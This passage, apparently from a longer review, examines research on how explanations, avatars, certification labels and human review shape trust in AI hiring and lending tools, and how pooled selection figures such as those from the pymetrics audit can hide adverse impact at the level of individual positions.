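They also rated how much they thought their ethnicity had affected their treatment. The average was 2.19 out of 5 when the avatar was of another race and 1.82 when it was of the same race. Both averages are on the "disagree" side, so most people didn't suspect ethnic bias, but they ruled it out less firmly when the avatar was of another race.

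Lau and colleagues conclude that an avatar's identity affects judgments of fairness and bias more than it affects trust. This is hard to establish because participants who began to suspect bias after the rejection had already rated their trust and could not lower the rating.

The results are also fragile. Each combination of race and sex had only one face, so a difference between Black and white avatars might arise because one man's face looked friendlier. The significant results have p-values between 0.019 and 0.040. There were about a dozen outcomes, most of them tested in several ways, so chance alone would probably produce a few results like that. The conversations varied as well as the faces, because a language model held each one live. One participant was surprised by the rejection because the interviewer had praised their answers.

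### Explanations with nothing in them

Employers offer explanations as a reason to trust their decisions. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) examines whether an explanation has to contain any information to win trust.

The idea came from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues at a library photocopier. When a researcher asked to go first to copy a few pages, without giving a reason, 60% of people agreed. When the researcher claimed to be in a rush, 94% agreed. When the researcher gave the reason "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier, 93% agreed.

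Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people with backgrounds in IT a mock-up of an app that recommends meals. Participants had to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and for lunch the app recommended a salad. Ten participants saw no explanations, and ten saw real ones, which described how the app used the mother's details and how certain its recommendations were. The other ten saw empty explanations, such as the statement that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

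| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agreed that the explanations had made the algorithm more understandable | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Eight people therefore felt that they understood the algorithm better after reading text that told them nothing about how it worked.

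Because the groups were so small, Eiband and colleagues only described the answers and ran no statistical tests. Chance would produce a gap as large as 0 against 4 salads about 9% of the time, though it would very rarely produce one as large as 2 against 9 on the trust question. One of the empty explanations gave no real reason, only "since it was calculated by the algorithm", but it did promise participants the best result if they followed the recommendation. All four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so the promise may have persuaded them, rather than the mere presence of a reason.

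Even so, the experiment exposes a weakness in much of the research on explanations. When researchers compare a real explanation with none, they can't tell whether people responded to its content or just to being given one. The loan pilot by Schoeffer and colleagues has this problem. Eiband and colleagues recommend adding a group that sees an empty explanation. For the call-centre tool, an empty explanation might read: "We ask for your employment history so that our fair-hiring system can take it into account."

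Explanations can raise or lower trust. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study of software that searches for the best settings for a task, people's overall trust scores rose whether the explanation used rules, a picture or ordinary language. But *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reports that full explanations lowered trust in a trustworthy system compared with no explanation, perhaps because they were too long or complex. Shorter explanations of why the system had chosen one action over another led to more trust than the full ones. So an employer that explains a fair tool thoroughly could end up with less trust than one that explains it briefly.

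### True labels that people read too much into

An accurate label can also mislead people who conclude more from it than the certifier checked. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) studied an existing Swiss label for digital services. Auditors award it after checking 35 criteria under four headings: security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction".

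The researchers surveyed 302 people, representative of the Swiss population in age and gender. Each chose one high-stakes use of AI (hiring, medical diagnosis or loan approval) and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations. They rated their trust in both from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and rated both again, assuming the AI now had it. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones.

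The study had no comparison group that rated the system twice without seeing a label. Participants who rated the system before and after reading about the label could have guessed what the researchers expected, so some of the nine-point rise may reflect politeness rather than greater trust.

Interviews with 12 other people showed how the label might be misread. Eleven said the security criteria covered what they had in mind, but only two said this of the criteria for fair user interaction. Those criteria require, for example, equal treatment of all users and no price discrimination based on their data. A vendor that applied the same cut-off to everyone might well meet such a standard even with an impact ratio of 0.75. An applicant who saw the word "fair" on the careers page could easily, and wrongly, take it to mean that women had as good a chance as men. Survey participants rated the importance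 of fair user interaction at 81 out of 100, so people may highly value a criterion that few of them understand as the certifier does.

Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (*In seal we trust?*, 2024) similarly found that participants understood seals that verify an AI system less well than other kinds of seal, but wanted that verification the most. In this preregistered experiment, seals generally had no effect on trust, though trust did rise among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

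One proposed reason for the conflicting results is that labels affect trust in some systems more than in others. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes a theory in which labels work best for systems that seem moderately trustworthy and do little for those at either extreme. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), which is about automated investment advice, describes a slightly different version, in which labels raise trust only in systems below a certain level of trustworthiness. If the second version is right, labels could reduce resolution. Suppose recruiters would trust a fair tool at 80 and an unfair one at 50, and both tools have an accurate data-protection seal. If the seal adds nothing to the first rating and 15 points to the second, the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 15.

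Labels can also make people lose more trust when a system performs badly. The vendor OwnYourAI summarises research in which an unreliable certified system lost more trust than an uncertified one because people had expected more of it. People can correct a mistaken impression this way only if they can see the system fail, and an applicant who sees a single result usually can't.

### False explanations, and a definition of misleading ones

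The displays discussed so far were either empty or accurate but incomplete. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) used made-up explanations. They asked 80 people to guess whether each of ten old songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants then saw the predictions of a supposed AI, which was right only half the time, and could change their answers. Half the participants also read a plausible reason for each prediction, which a chatbot had written based on a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

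People who read these bogus reasons followed the AI's suggestions less often and were more critical of its performance, yet they reported more trust in it. However, the two groups differed from the start. Before anyone saw the AI's predictions, the group given explanations had spent longer on the songs and got 70% of them right, compared with 63% in the other group, so they had better reason to keep their own answers. Only 31 of the 80 participants completed the trust questionnaire. Still, the result is a reason not to infer trust from reliance. The robo-advisor study raises the reverse possibility, that a label could change how people invest without changing the trust they report.

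A false explanation is an obvious way to mislead people, but an explanation can mislead without containing a false sentence. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, therefore define a misleading explanation by its effect. It is one that leads people to a different verdict on whether to trust a model from the one they would reach on seeing the model itself:

verdict after seeing the explanation ≠ verdict after seeing the model

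Strictly, the right-hand side is the correct verdict, which Lakkaraju and Bastani establish by showing people the model. The definition applies in both directions, so an explanation is also misleading if it makes people distrust a model they would otherwise have trusted. An empty explanation that wins trust for a good tool is not misleading in this sense, because people would have trusted the tool if they had seen how it worked. Their trust is still unwarranted by the standard of Jacovi and colleagues, because they would have trusted a bad tool just as much.

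Lakkaraju and Bastani tested the idea on 41 law students with at least some knowledge of bail decisions. In an earlier survey, the students had most wanted a bail model to leave out race and gender, and to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two factors. Each student saw either this model or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. All three explanations matched the model's predictions at least 97% of the time.

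| What the student saw | Race and gender appear | Jail record and missed court dates appear | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| An explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| An explanation | No | No | 70% |
| An explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

The model was the same throughout, but students who saw the last explanation were 9.8 times as likely to trust it as those who saw the model itself. That multiple is imprecise because each group had only about ten students. In the group that saw the model, 9.1% is probably one person in 11, and if a second person had trusted it, the multiple would have been about five. Still, the gap between 9% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance. It appeared even though the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

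The students wanted a model that ignored race and gender, and nothing they saw suggested that this one used either. An explanation can match nearly all of a model's predictions and still list different factors from the ones the model uses, because other details about a defendant are correlated with race. In Schlicker and colleagues' terms, the students' judgment was justified but inaccurate. More information may help more than closer reading. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other participants explore various explanations of the model for themselves, including how it treated defendants of different races or genders, only one trusted it.

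This definition compares people's verdict with the one they would reach if they saw the model's rules, not with the model's results. The students judged which factors the model used, but had no figures on how many Black and white defendants it would keep in jail. A model that takes gender into account can be fairer, as the COMPAS scores for women showed, so even a verdict based on the full rules might not match substantive fairness.

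These cases put the mistake in different places, and so call for different remedies. Suppose the call-centre tool still has its impact ratio of 0.75:

| What the careers page contains | What an applicant wrongly concludes | Where the mistake arises |
|---|---|---|
| "Our algorithm considers your details because they matter for fair selection" | The vendor has explained why the tool is fair | She takes the form of a reason for a reason |
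| A genuine seal for data protection and equal treatment of users | Women are as likely to get through as men | She applies the seal to something the certifier didn't check |
| "Independent tests found equal selection rates" when they found 60% and 45% | Women are as likely to get through as men | The statement is false |

A careful reader could avoid the first mistake without help. To avoid the second, she needs to know what the certifier checked. She can't avoid the third by reading the page, however carefully.

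### Whether it is reasonable to respond to presentation

People may be right to trust a tool more when it comes with an explanation, even an uninformative one. A firm that explains itself may be more careful than one that doesn't, in which case the explanation is some evidence about its tools. *Bridging the Communication Gap* makes a related point using signalling theory, the study of how people's actions reveal what they are like. On this view, users can learn from a label about both the model's properties and the provider's willingness to be open.

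The argument is sound if careful firms really do explain themselves more often. Suppose half of all vendors have fair tools, and that 80% of these vendors publish an explanation, compared with 60% of the others. By Bayes' rule, someone who sees an explanation should put the probability that the tool is fair at:

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.57

A rise from 50% to 57% would be reasonable even if she didn't read the explanation. In an experiment, chance decides who sees an explanation, so its presence is no evidence about the system. But participants may not know this, and may be applying a habit that serves them well elsewhere. The size of a change in trust can't show whether the change is reasonable either. A trust rating is not a probability, so the Swiss participants' nine-point rise can't be compared directly with the seven-point rise in this example, though the numbers are close.

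It is more useful to look at which displays people respond to. Wischnewski and colleagues found that people respond more to a seal when they trust its issuer, as they should if they treat the seal as evidence. Whether they are right to treat it as evidence depends partly on how easily a careless vendor could get the same seal.

The empty explanations fit less well. Any firm can write that it needs some details because the algorithm needs them, so the sentence is little evidence that a firm is careful. It might even count against the firm, which could have given a reason and didn't. Yet nine of the ten people who read such sentences said they trusted the algorithm.

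The avatar results are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that trust responds to evidence of fairness. Lau and colleagues found that participants rated the outcome as equally fair when the interviewer matched both their race and sex and when it matched neither, and as less fair when it matched only one. If participants had taken resemblance as a sign of fair treatment, their ratings should have been highest when both matched, lowest when neither did, and in between when only one did. If the pattern is real, it is hard to see what evidence about fairness they could have been responding to.

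If people use presentation as a substitute for evidence, they should also pay less attention to it when they can see how well a system works. Two experiments suggest this, though they used different tasks. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), participants used systems that varied widely in accuracy. Explanations did not raise reported trust in any system, and lowered it for the most accurate one. Participants distrusted the least accurate system whatever explanation came with it. In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), 162 participants also used an unreliable system, but for a task in which people can hardly tell whether a prediction is correct. Potentially misleading explanations led to higher trust than predictions alone. Screening applicants is much closer to this second situation.

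Even when an explanation is good evidence that a firm is careful, it isn't evidence about a particular tool or decision. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations from a language model made people rely more on both its correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on the incorrect answers when there was something they could check, such as a cited source or an inconsistency within the explanation.

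An experiment on hiring could separate inference from persuasion by also giving recruiters the figures. All of them could see an audit of several thousand recent applicants with an impact ratio of 0.75, and half could also see a statement about the vendor's commitment to fairness. The statement might tell them something about how the vendor will behave next year, but it can add almost nothing to what they know about the tool's present selection rates. If the recruiters who saw it had more trust that the tool selects men and women equally, inferring that the vendor is careful would not justify the difference.

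## Whether perceived fairness leads to better decisions

A recruiter's opinion of a screening tool affects applicants mainly through how she acts on its recommendations. She may override the tool more often if she thinks it is unfair, and employers who keep a person in the process usually hope that her overrides will catch its mistakes. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. The protection this review gives applicants depends on which recommendations the reviewers override.

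### Four outcomes of a recommendation

A recommendation can be correct or incorrect, and a reviewer can follow or override it. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, name the four combinations:

| | Reviewer follows it | Reviewer overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | Correct adherence | Detrimental overriding |
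| Incorrect recommendation | Detrimental adherence | Corrective overriding |

The final decision is right after correct adherence or corrective overriding. If a is the share of recommendations that are correct, d the share of correct ones that the reviewer overrides, and c the share of incorrect ones that she overrides, then:

accuracy = a × (1 − d) + (1 − a) × c

Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are correct, and a recruiter overrides 12 of them. The vendor then adds an explanation, and on the next 100 she overrides 24. Her overrides have doubled, but that could have happened in very different ways:

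| | Correct recommendations overridden | Incorrect recommendations overridden | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the explanation | 8 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76 |
| After, if she has learned to spot errors | 8 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 88 |
| After, if she is only more suspicious | 16 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72 |

In the last row she catches twice as many errors as before, but her decisions are worse overall. A vendor could truthfully advertise the increase in errors caught. To find out whether her judgment has improved, a researcher has to know which recommendations were correct and compare her overrides of correct recommendations with her overrides of incorrect ones.

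### The same recommendations with different words highlighted

Schoeffer and colleagues ran such a comparison with 600 people recruited through Prolific. Participants read 14 short biographies, saw a tool's guess about whether each person was a professor or a teacher, and gave their own answer, earning £0.05 for each correct one. Recruiters searching online often do a similar task, working out a candidate's occupation from a written profile. Software that does this tends to make more mistakes about women in male-dominated occupations.

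A third of the participants saw only the tool's guesses. The others also saw an explanation that highlighted the words that had influenced the guesses most. One group saw task-relevant words highlighted, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd", while the other saw words that predict gender, including "she", "husband" and "wife" and less obvious ones such as "dance" and "engineering".

The explanations were genuine. Schoeffer and colleagues had trained two models, one on each vocabulary, and picked biographies on which the models agreed. All participants therefore saw identical recommendations, and only the explanations differed. The tool was right about eight of the 14 people, and all six of its mistakes fitted gender stereotypes:

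| | Tool's guess: teacher | Tool's guess: professor |
|---|---|---|
| Women who were teachers | 3 | 0 |
| Women who were professors | 3 | 1 |
| Men who were teachers | 1 | 3 |
| Men who were professors | 0 | 3 |

Participants rated the tool's fairness after the task, except in the group without explanations, who had seen nothing of how it worked. The main results were:

| | No explanation | Task-relevant words | Gendered words |
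|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Perceived fairness (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gender gap in mistaking professors for teachers | 19.3 points | Wider | 9.7 points |
| Gender gap in mistaking teachers for professors | 19.0 points | Wider | Narrower |

The differences in accuracy between groups could be due to chance (p = 0.26). Someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 57.1%, and no group did much better or worse than that. Participants overrode many recommendations, but their corrective and detrimental overrides nearly cancelled out.

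People who saw gendered words thought the tool less fair and overrode it more. Gallaga's University of Texas summary, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, puts the difference from the group that saw task-relevant words at 4.5 percentage points, or less than one biography in 14. People who saw gendered words also overrode significantly more correct recommendations than people who saw no explanation. Neither explanation improved the ratio of corrective to detrimental overrides.

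The same pattern appeared across individuals. Participants who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of recommendations on average, while those who gave the highest overrode 31%. But corrective and detrimental overrides both increased as ratings fell, so a low opinion of the tool predicted how often people overrode it, not whether they chose the right cases. The low opinion may not have caused the overrides. Participants gave their ratings at the end, and some might have rated the tool lower because they had just rejected many of its recommendations.

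### How gaps can narrow without better judgment

The gender gaps changed a lot, while accuracy hardly moved. Participants without explanations wrongly called professors teachers in 41.3% of answers about women and 21.9% of answers about men. They made the opposite mistake, calling a teacher a professor, in 58.9% of answers about men and 39.9% of answers about women.

When the highlighting drew attention to gender, participants were more likely to override the tool if it had labelled a woman a teacher, whether or not she was one. This corrected the labels of some women professors but mislabelled some women teachers. As a simplified example of the effect on the gaps, suppose the tool labels 100 women as teachers and 100 men as professors, and half the labels in each group are correct. A reviewer who can't tell which labels are wrong overrides 30% in each group. After seeing gendered words,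 she overrides 50% of the women's labels, still without knowing which are wrong, and still overrides 30% of the men's.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women professors called teachers | 70% | 50% |
| Men professors called teachers | 30% | 30% |
| Women teachers called professors | 30% | 50% |
| Men teachers called professors | 70% | 70% |
| Right decisions about the women | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

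Both gaps halve, from 40 points to 20, and she is no better at spotting errors. In the real experiment, the gendered words also affected answers about men, and slightly more of the male professors were classified as teachers.

Highlighting task-relevant words had the opposite effect. When "research" is highlighted in a man's biography, readers have a seemingly good reason to accept the tool's guess that he is a professor, and participants became less likely to override that guess even when he was a teacher. Fewer male professors were misclassified as teachers, and more male teachers as professors, so both gaps widened. This group also considered its tool fairer than the other group considered its own, although both tools made the same guesses.

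Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind are not a reliable way to make decisions fairer. They don't claim that the same shifts would occur everywhere, and there are reasons to expect differences. The participants were members of the public, not recruiters, and they chose between two occupations rather than comparing candidates. The explanations were only highlighted words, and each participant saw only one of two types of word, whereas an ordinary tool would probably mix them. The researchers also left out easy biographies and included many errors, so the tool was wrong far more often than an employer would probably tolerate. They included no mistakes that went against stereotype, such as the tool taking a woman teacher for a professor. If the tool had made many of those, extra suspicion about its guesses on women might have produced a different result.

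### When the bias comes through a proxy

Reviewers can see the problem when a screening tool relies on gendered words such as "she". But the tool is more likely to rely on a proxy, a detail that stands in for gender, which a reviewer may not recognise. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) compared the two situations in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, in which 350 people judged whether loan applicants would repay on time.

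In each set of ten applicants, the tool predicted that three of the five men but only two of the five women would repay on time, a female-to-male ratio of 0.67. Some participants used a model that took gender into account directly. Others saw each applicant's university instead of gender, and their model penalised women's colleges. Within each version, some participants also got a chart showing how much each detail had counted for or against the applicant.

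After participants had judged ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told them all that the tool had failed the four-fifths rule. In the university version, some also learned which colleges were associated with women. Participants then judged ten more applicants. The table shows the effects on how fair they thought the tool was and on the ratio of women to men in their own approvals. For the university version, it gives the results for those who learned about the colleges.

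| Change | Gender shown: perceived fairness | Gender shown: approval ratio | University shown: perceived fairness | University shown: approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, compared with none | Fell | Worsened | No clear change | Worsened |
| Disclosure, without explanations | No clear change | No clear change | Fell | No clear change |
| Disclosure, with explanations | No clear change | No clear change | Fell | Improved |
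| Both together, compared with neither | Fell | No clear change | Fell | No clear change |

Explanations helped people see direct bias but not bias through a proxy. In both cases, explanations also led people to approve fewer women. Some participants took the chart's penalty for a women's college as evidence of the college's quality, and wrote that the applicant hadn't gone to a good one. A fair-minded reviewer could make the same mistake with a hiring tool that penalizes career breaks, by reading the penalty as evidence that career breaks predict poor work.

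People could also recognise unfairness without acting on it. In the university version, participants who learned about the bias and the colleges but had no charts rated the tool less fair, yet their approvals were no more even. One participant worried about discrimination but couldn't tell from the profiles where it was happening. When people also had the charts, this disclosure improved their approval ratio. But their approvals were still no more even than those of people who had seen neither, so the disclosure seems mainly to have undone the harm from the charts.

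Accuracy rose with explanations but fell by about one percentage point when participants with charts learned about the bias and the colleges. These figures need careful interpretation because Goyal and colleagues added gender to real loan records so that men were more likely to have repaid. A participant who copied the tool's preference for men would therefore score better without spotting any errors. The before-and-after comparisons are also limited because everyone received at least the warning about the four-fifths rule, so practice or a wish to please the researchers may explain part of the change in the second round.

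When people saw a tool using gender, the gaps narrowed in the biographies experiment, but decisions became less even in the loan experiment. One possible reason is that the biographies showed only gendered words, which left people with no respectable reason to agree with the tool. The loan charts listed gender beside details such as the size of the loan and the applicant's occupation, so a participant who disliked the use of gender could still find other grounds for refusing a woman a loan.

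### When nothing draws attention to bias

Many reviewers see only the AI's recommendation. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied how closely people follow biased recommendations when nobody has mentioned bias. They told participants that the study was about whether AI recommendations were similar to people's and whether they saved time.

For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates. Two candidates were white men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth was unqualified. The researchers had matched the four qualified candidates using ratings from other people, and indicated race through names and membership of student or cultural groups. Depending on the round, a simulated AI gave no recommendations, treated both groups equally, or favoured one group moderately or severely. The moderate bias either matched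 that of three real language models or reversed its direction.

Anyone who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to choose both from one group and one, or half, from the other. The table shows how often participants chose both white candidates for high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner. The impact ratios follow from those figures.

| AI recommendations | Chose both white candidates | Impact ratio |
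|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 0.99 |
| Equal | 49% | 0.98 |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% | 0.71 |
| Severely favoured white candidates | 90% | 0.58 |
| Moderately favoured the other candidates | 25% | 0.71 |
| Severely favoured the other candidates | 9% | 0.57 |

Without AI recommendations, participants chose almost evenly between the groups. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants favoured each group about as often as the AI did. They resisted severe bias only slightly, given that the lowest ratio possible in this design was 0.50. For low-status jobs, they also followed the severely biased recommendations, whichever group the AI favoured.

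The analysis covers 528 participants and 1,526 decisions, about two-thirds of those the researchers collected. They dropped decisions in which participants picked the unqualified candidate, and they dropped others because of a mistake in the proportions of early recommendations. The round without AI always came first, so fatigue or practice could explain some of the difference between it and later rounds. But they can't explain the main result, because the equal and biased recommendations came afterwards in random order.

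Wilson and colleagues asked participants how good the recommendations were and how much they had mattered, but their main analysis has no measure of perceived fairness. Participants' opinions of the recommendations did not predict their behaviour well. Among people who said the recommendations were unimportant, severe bias moved choices by only about 4 percentage points on average when it fitted racial stereotypes about status, but by about 49 points when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist the kind of bias they recognise. The analysis was exploratory, but it fits an earlier experiment they cite, by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which people relied less on recommendations when they noticed the bias.

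These decisions can't be sorted into the four outcomes because the qualified candidates were equally good. Each choice was defensible, so a reviewer checking for bad individual decisions would have found none to override.

### Professional reviewers

Gaudeul and colleagues tested professionals, who may behave differently from online volunteers because they know the work and answer for the results. The professionals followed the discriminatory tool as often as the fair one, even though those who used the discriminatory tool were warned that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The 1,411 participants chose between pairs of applicants and earned more if the people they chose performed well, so they had a reason to follow a tool they disapproved of. In later interviews, some said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

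The "fair" tool in that experiment left out gender and nationality. Using it reduced bias between men and women but not between Germans and Italians, partly because participants overrode it in favour of applicants they already preferred. Such overriding can undo some of the benefit of a fairer tool, even when reviewers know the tool is fairer.

Field data from Denmark are more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal and Kaya's employer. For each vacancy, recruiters could check a list of 100 recommended CVs first or go straight to searching the database themselves. The table gives the impact ratio for women, counting everyone with an available CV as an applicant.

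| Who chose the candidates | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|
| The tool alone, using its top recommendations | 0.70 |
| Recruiters choosing from the tool's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list and searched | 0.81 |
| Recruiters searching after they had checked the list | 0.88 |
| All candidates contacted when recruiters checked the list | 0.85 |

The Jobindex recruiters did not simply copy the tool's imbalance. This may be partly because, unlike the participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, they could look beyond the recommended candidates and were choosing among people who differed in quality.

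Perceived unfairness is a less likely explanation, because the site hid candidates' names, photographs and gender. Recruiters could have guessed gender from other details, but nobody asked them what they thought of the tool. They also chose when to check the list, often based on the job's industry and difficulty, so the higher ratio on jobs where they checked it may reflect the kind of vacancy. The ratios also can't show whether recruiters contacted the right people. A recruiter could raise the ratio by finding capable women the tool had missed, or by contacting more women regardless of ability.

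### Whether it is worth shifting errors

If decisions become more even, it may not matter to some people whether reviewers have learned to spot errors. In the biographies experiment, gendered highlighting halved the gender gap in mistaking professors for teachers, with no clear loss of accuracy. This was an improvement by the standard of equal error rates, and a woman professor who now hears about a suitable job benefits regardless of the reviewer's reasoning. Schoeffer and colleagues accept that outcomes can become fairer in this way.

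Overriding without knowing which recommendations are wrong can even be sensible. Suppose a recruiter believes that taking a professor for a teacher does three times as much harm as the opposite mistake. If q is the chance that the tool is wrong when it calls a woman a teacher, overriding does more good than harm when:

3 × q > 1 − q

This holds whenever q is above 25%. In the experiment q was 50%, because the tool was wrong about three of the six women it called teachers. Each override was as likely to correct a mistake as to cause one, which is why shifting errors reduced accuracy so little.

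The harm from extra overrides grows quickly as the tool gets more accurate. Suppose the tool labels 100 women as teachers and is right about 80 of them, while the other 20 are professors. A reviewer who can't tell which labels are wrong and raises her override rate from 30% to 50% correctly relabels four more professors but mislabels 16 more teachers. Her correct decisions fall from 62 to 50. Even if mislabeling a professor is counted as three times as bad as mislabeling a teacher, the extra overrides do more harm than good.

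Whether the shift is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the tool is wrong about each group and how much each mistake matters. Highlighted words don't show either of these. Participants overrode the tool more when the words looked gendered and less when they looked relevant, though it was wrong equally often in both cases. An employer that wants more equal errors would do better to measure the error rates and adjust the tool, where the law allows it, because it can then see in advance how many people each change would help or harm.

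## How a true summary can hide unfair results

An employer that measures its tool's results has to measure them for the specific job it is filling. Many vendors screen applicants for dozens of employers at once, and a figure that is accurate for all their results combined may be badly wrong for one job.

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two jobs, and 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for each:

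| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

The vendor can truthfully advertise equal overall selection rates. Yet each job's ratio is far below the four-fifths threshold, and if the groups had equal chances of selection for a job, a gap this wide would occur only about 0.5% of the time.

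The gaps cancel out in the total, but applicants still face them in each job. A member of group B who wants job 1 has a 40% chance of a recommendation. It doesn't help her that group B is recommended more often for job 2, which may be in another city or pay half as much. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case in which a tool recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses.

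In Lee and See's terms, this is a problem of functional specificity. A recruiter for job 1 should doubt the tool's treatment of group B, and a recruiter for job 2 should doubt its treatment of group A, but the pooled figure gives both the same reason to trust it.

Pooling can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist within any single job, because the pooled ratio partly depends on which jobs each group applies for. Suppose a vendor recommends 60% of applicants from both groups for one job and 20% from both groups for another. If 80 of 100 people from group A apply for the first job, 80 of 100 from group B apply for the second, and the rest of each group apply for the other job, the vendor recommends 52 people from group A and 28 from group B, for a pooled ratio of 0.54.

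### How pymetrics turns games into recommendations

The best-documented real case is pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play a set of short online games. Nobody wins or loses these games, which are meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how the company built a model for each client:

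1. Between 50 and 100 people who already did the job well played the games.
2. A data scientist trained a model to distinguish their play from that of other people in the company's database.
3. The data scientist tried the model on a test group, typically more than 10,000 past players, with each racial group and sex equally represented. If any group passed at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group, the data scientist looked for a fairer model. If none turned up, pymetrics deployed nothing.
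4. Applicants for the job played the games, and the employer received a recommendation about each one.

For the average position, the company recommended 58% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues think employers very probably rejected the rest without a person considering them, since positions attracted about 2,400 applications on average.

In a white paper on removing bias, pymetrics (2023) wrote, "we proactively debias each of our algorithms" to comply with federal rules. The word "each" makes this a claim about every model, not only the average.

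### What the company and its auditors checked

Researchers at pymetrics analysed real applicants' results and found no differences that would prompt scrutiny under US rules. But Bommasani and colleagues object that the researchers reported these results in aggregate rather than for each position.

The company also paid for an outside audit, which Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues carried out in the summer of 2020. They took precautions to stay independent. Pymetrics paid the full amount as a grant to Northeastern University before learning the findings. The auditors kept the right to publish unfavourable results, after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the published paper, but according to the paper they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

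The auditors examined the code for seven completed models and the data for one of them. They found that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They tried to get a biased model past the checks by manipulating the data on current employees, and failed. When a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value, and some racial groups had more gaps than others. The auditors tested other ways of filling the gaps and found that they made little difference to the impact ratios. They concluded that pymetrics had passed.

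The audit carefully examined what happened before a model assessed any real applicants. It did not cover the company's annual checks on models already in use. The auditors had also agreed not to examine groups defined by both race and sex, such as Black women, and they did not test whether the games predict job performance. Pymetrics planned to distribute their report, precisely titled *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, to clients. A client who heard only that pymetrics had passed an independent audit might easily have assumed that the results for its own applicants had passed too.

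A model can pass the test and still produce uneven results, because the people who apply for a particular job may differ from the test group. Suppose a model recommends 70% of recent graduates and 40% of everyone else, whatever their race, because recent graduates tend to play the games in a way it scores highly. In the test group, half the white players and half the Black players are recent graduates, so the model recommends 55% of each, a ratio of 1.0. For the job, 80% of the white applicants and 30% of the Black applicants are recent graduates. The same model recommends 64% of the white applicants and 49% of the Black applicants, a ratio of 0.77.

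The auditors saw this risk. They said they could not directly check whether the test group was representative, and regarded the company's later checks on real applicants as a reasonable safeguard. The project page for the 2026 study by Bommasani and colleagues cites the audit as an example of earlier research that missed adverse impact by studying the vendor's data as a whole. That is not quite right, since the audit didn't study real applicants' results at all. The audit's favorable results had different limitations from the company's, and breaking down the test group's results by job would not have been enough to fix them.

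### The results by position

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the company's records for December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

The results pooled across all positions look much as the company had reported. The tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is therefore 52.5 ÷ 58.3, or 0.90.

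The picture changed when the researchers took each position separately and compared each group with the most selected group for that position:

| | Positions with enough data | Adverse impact, before correction | Adverse impact, after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian applicants | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
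| Hispanic applicants | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
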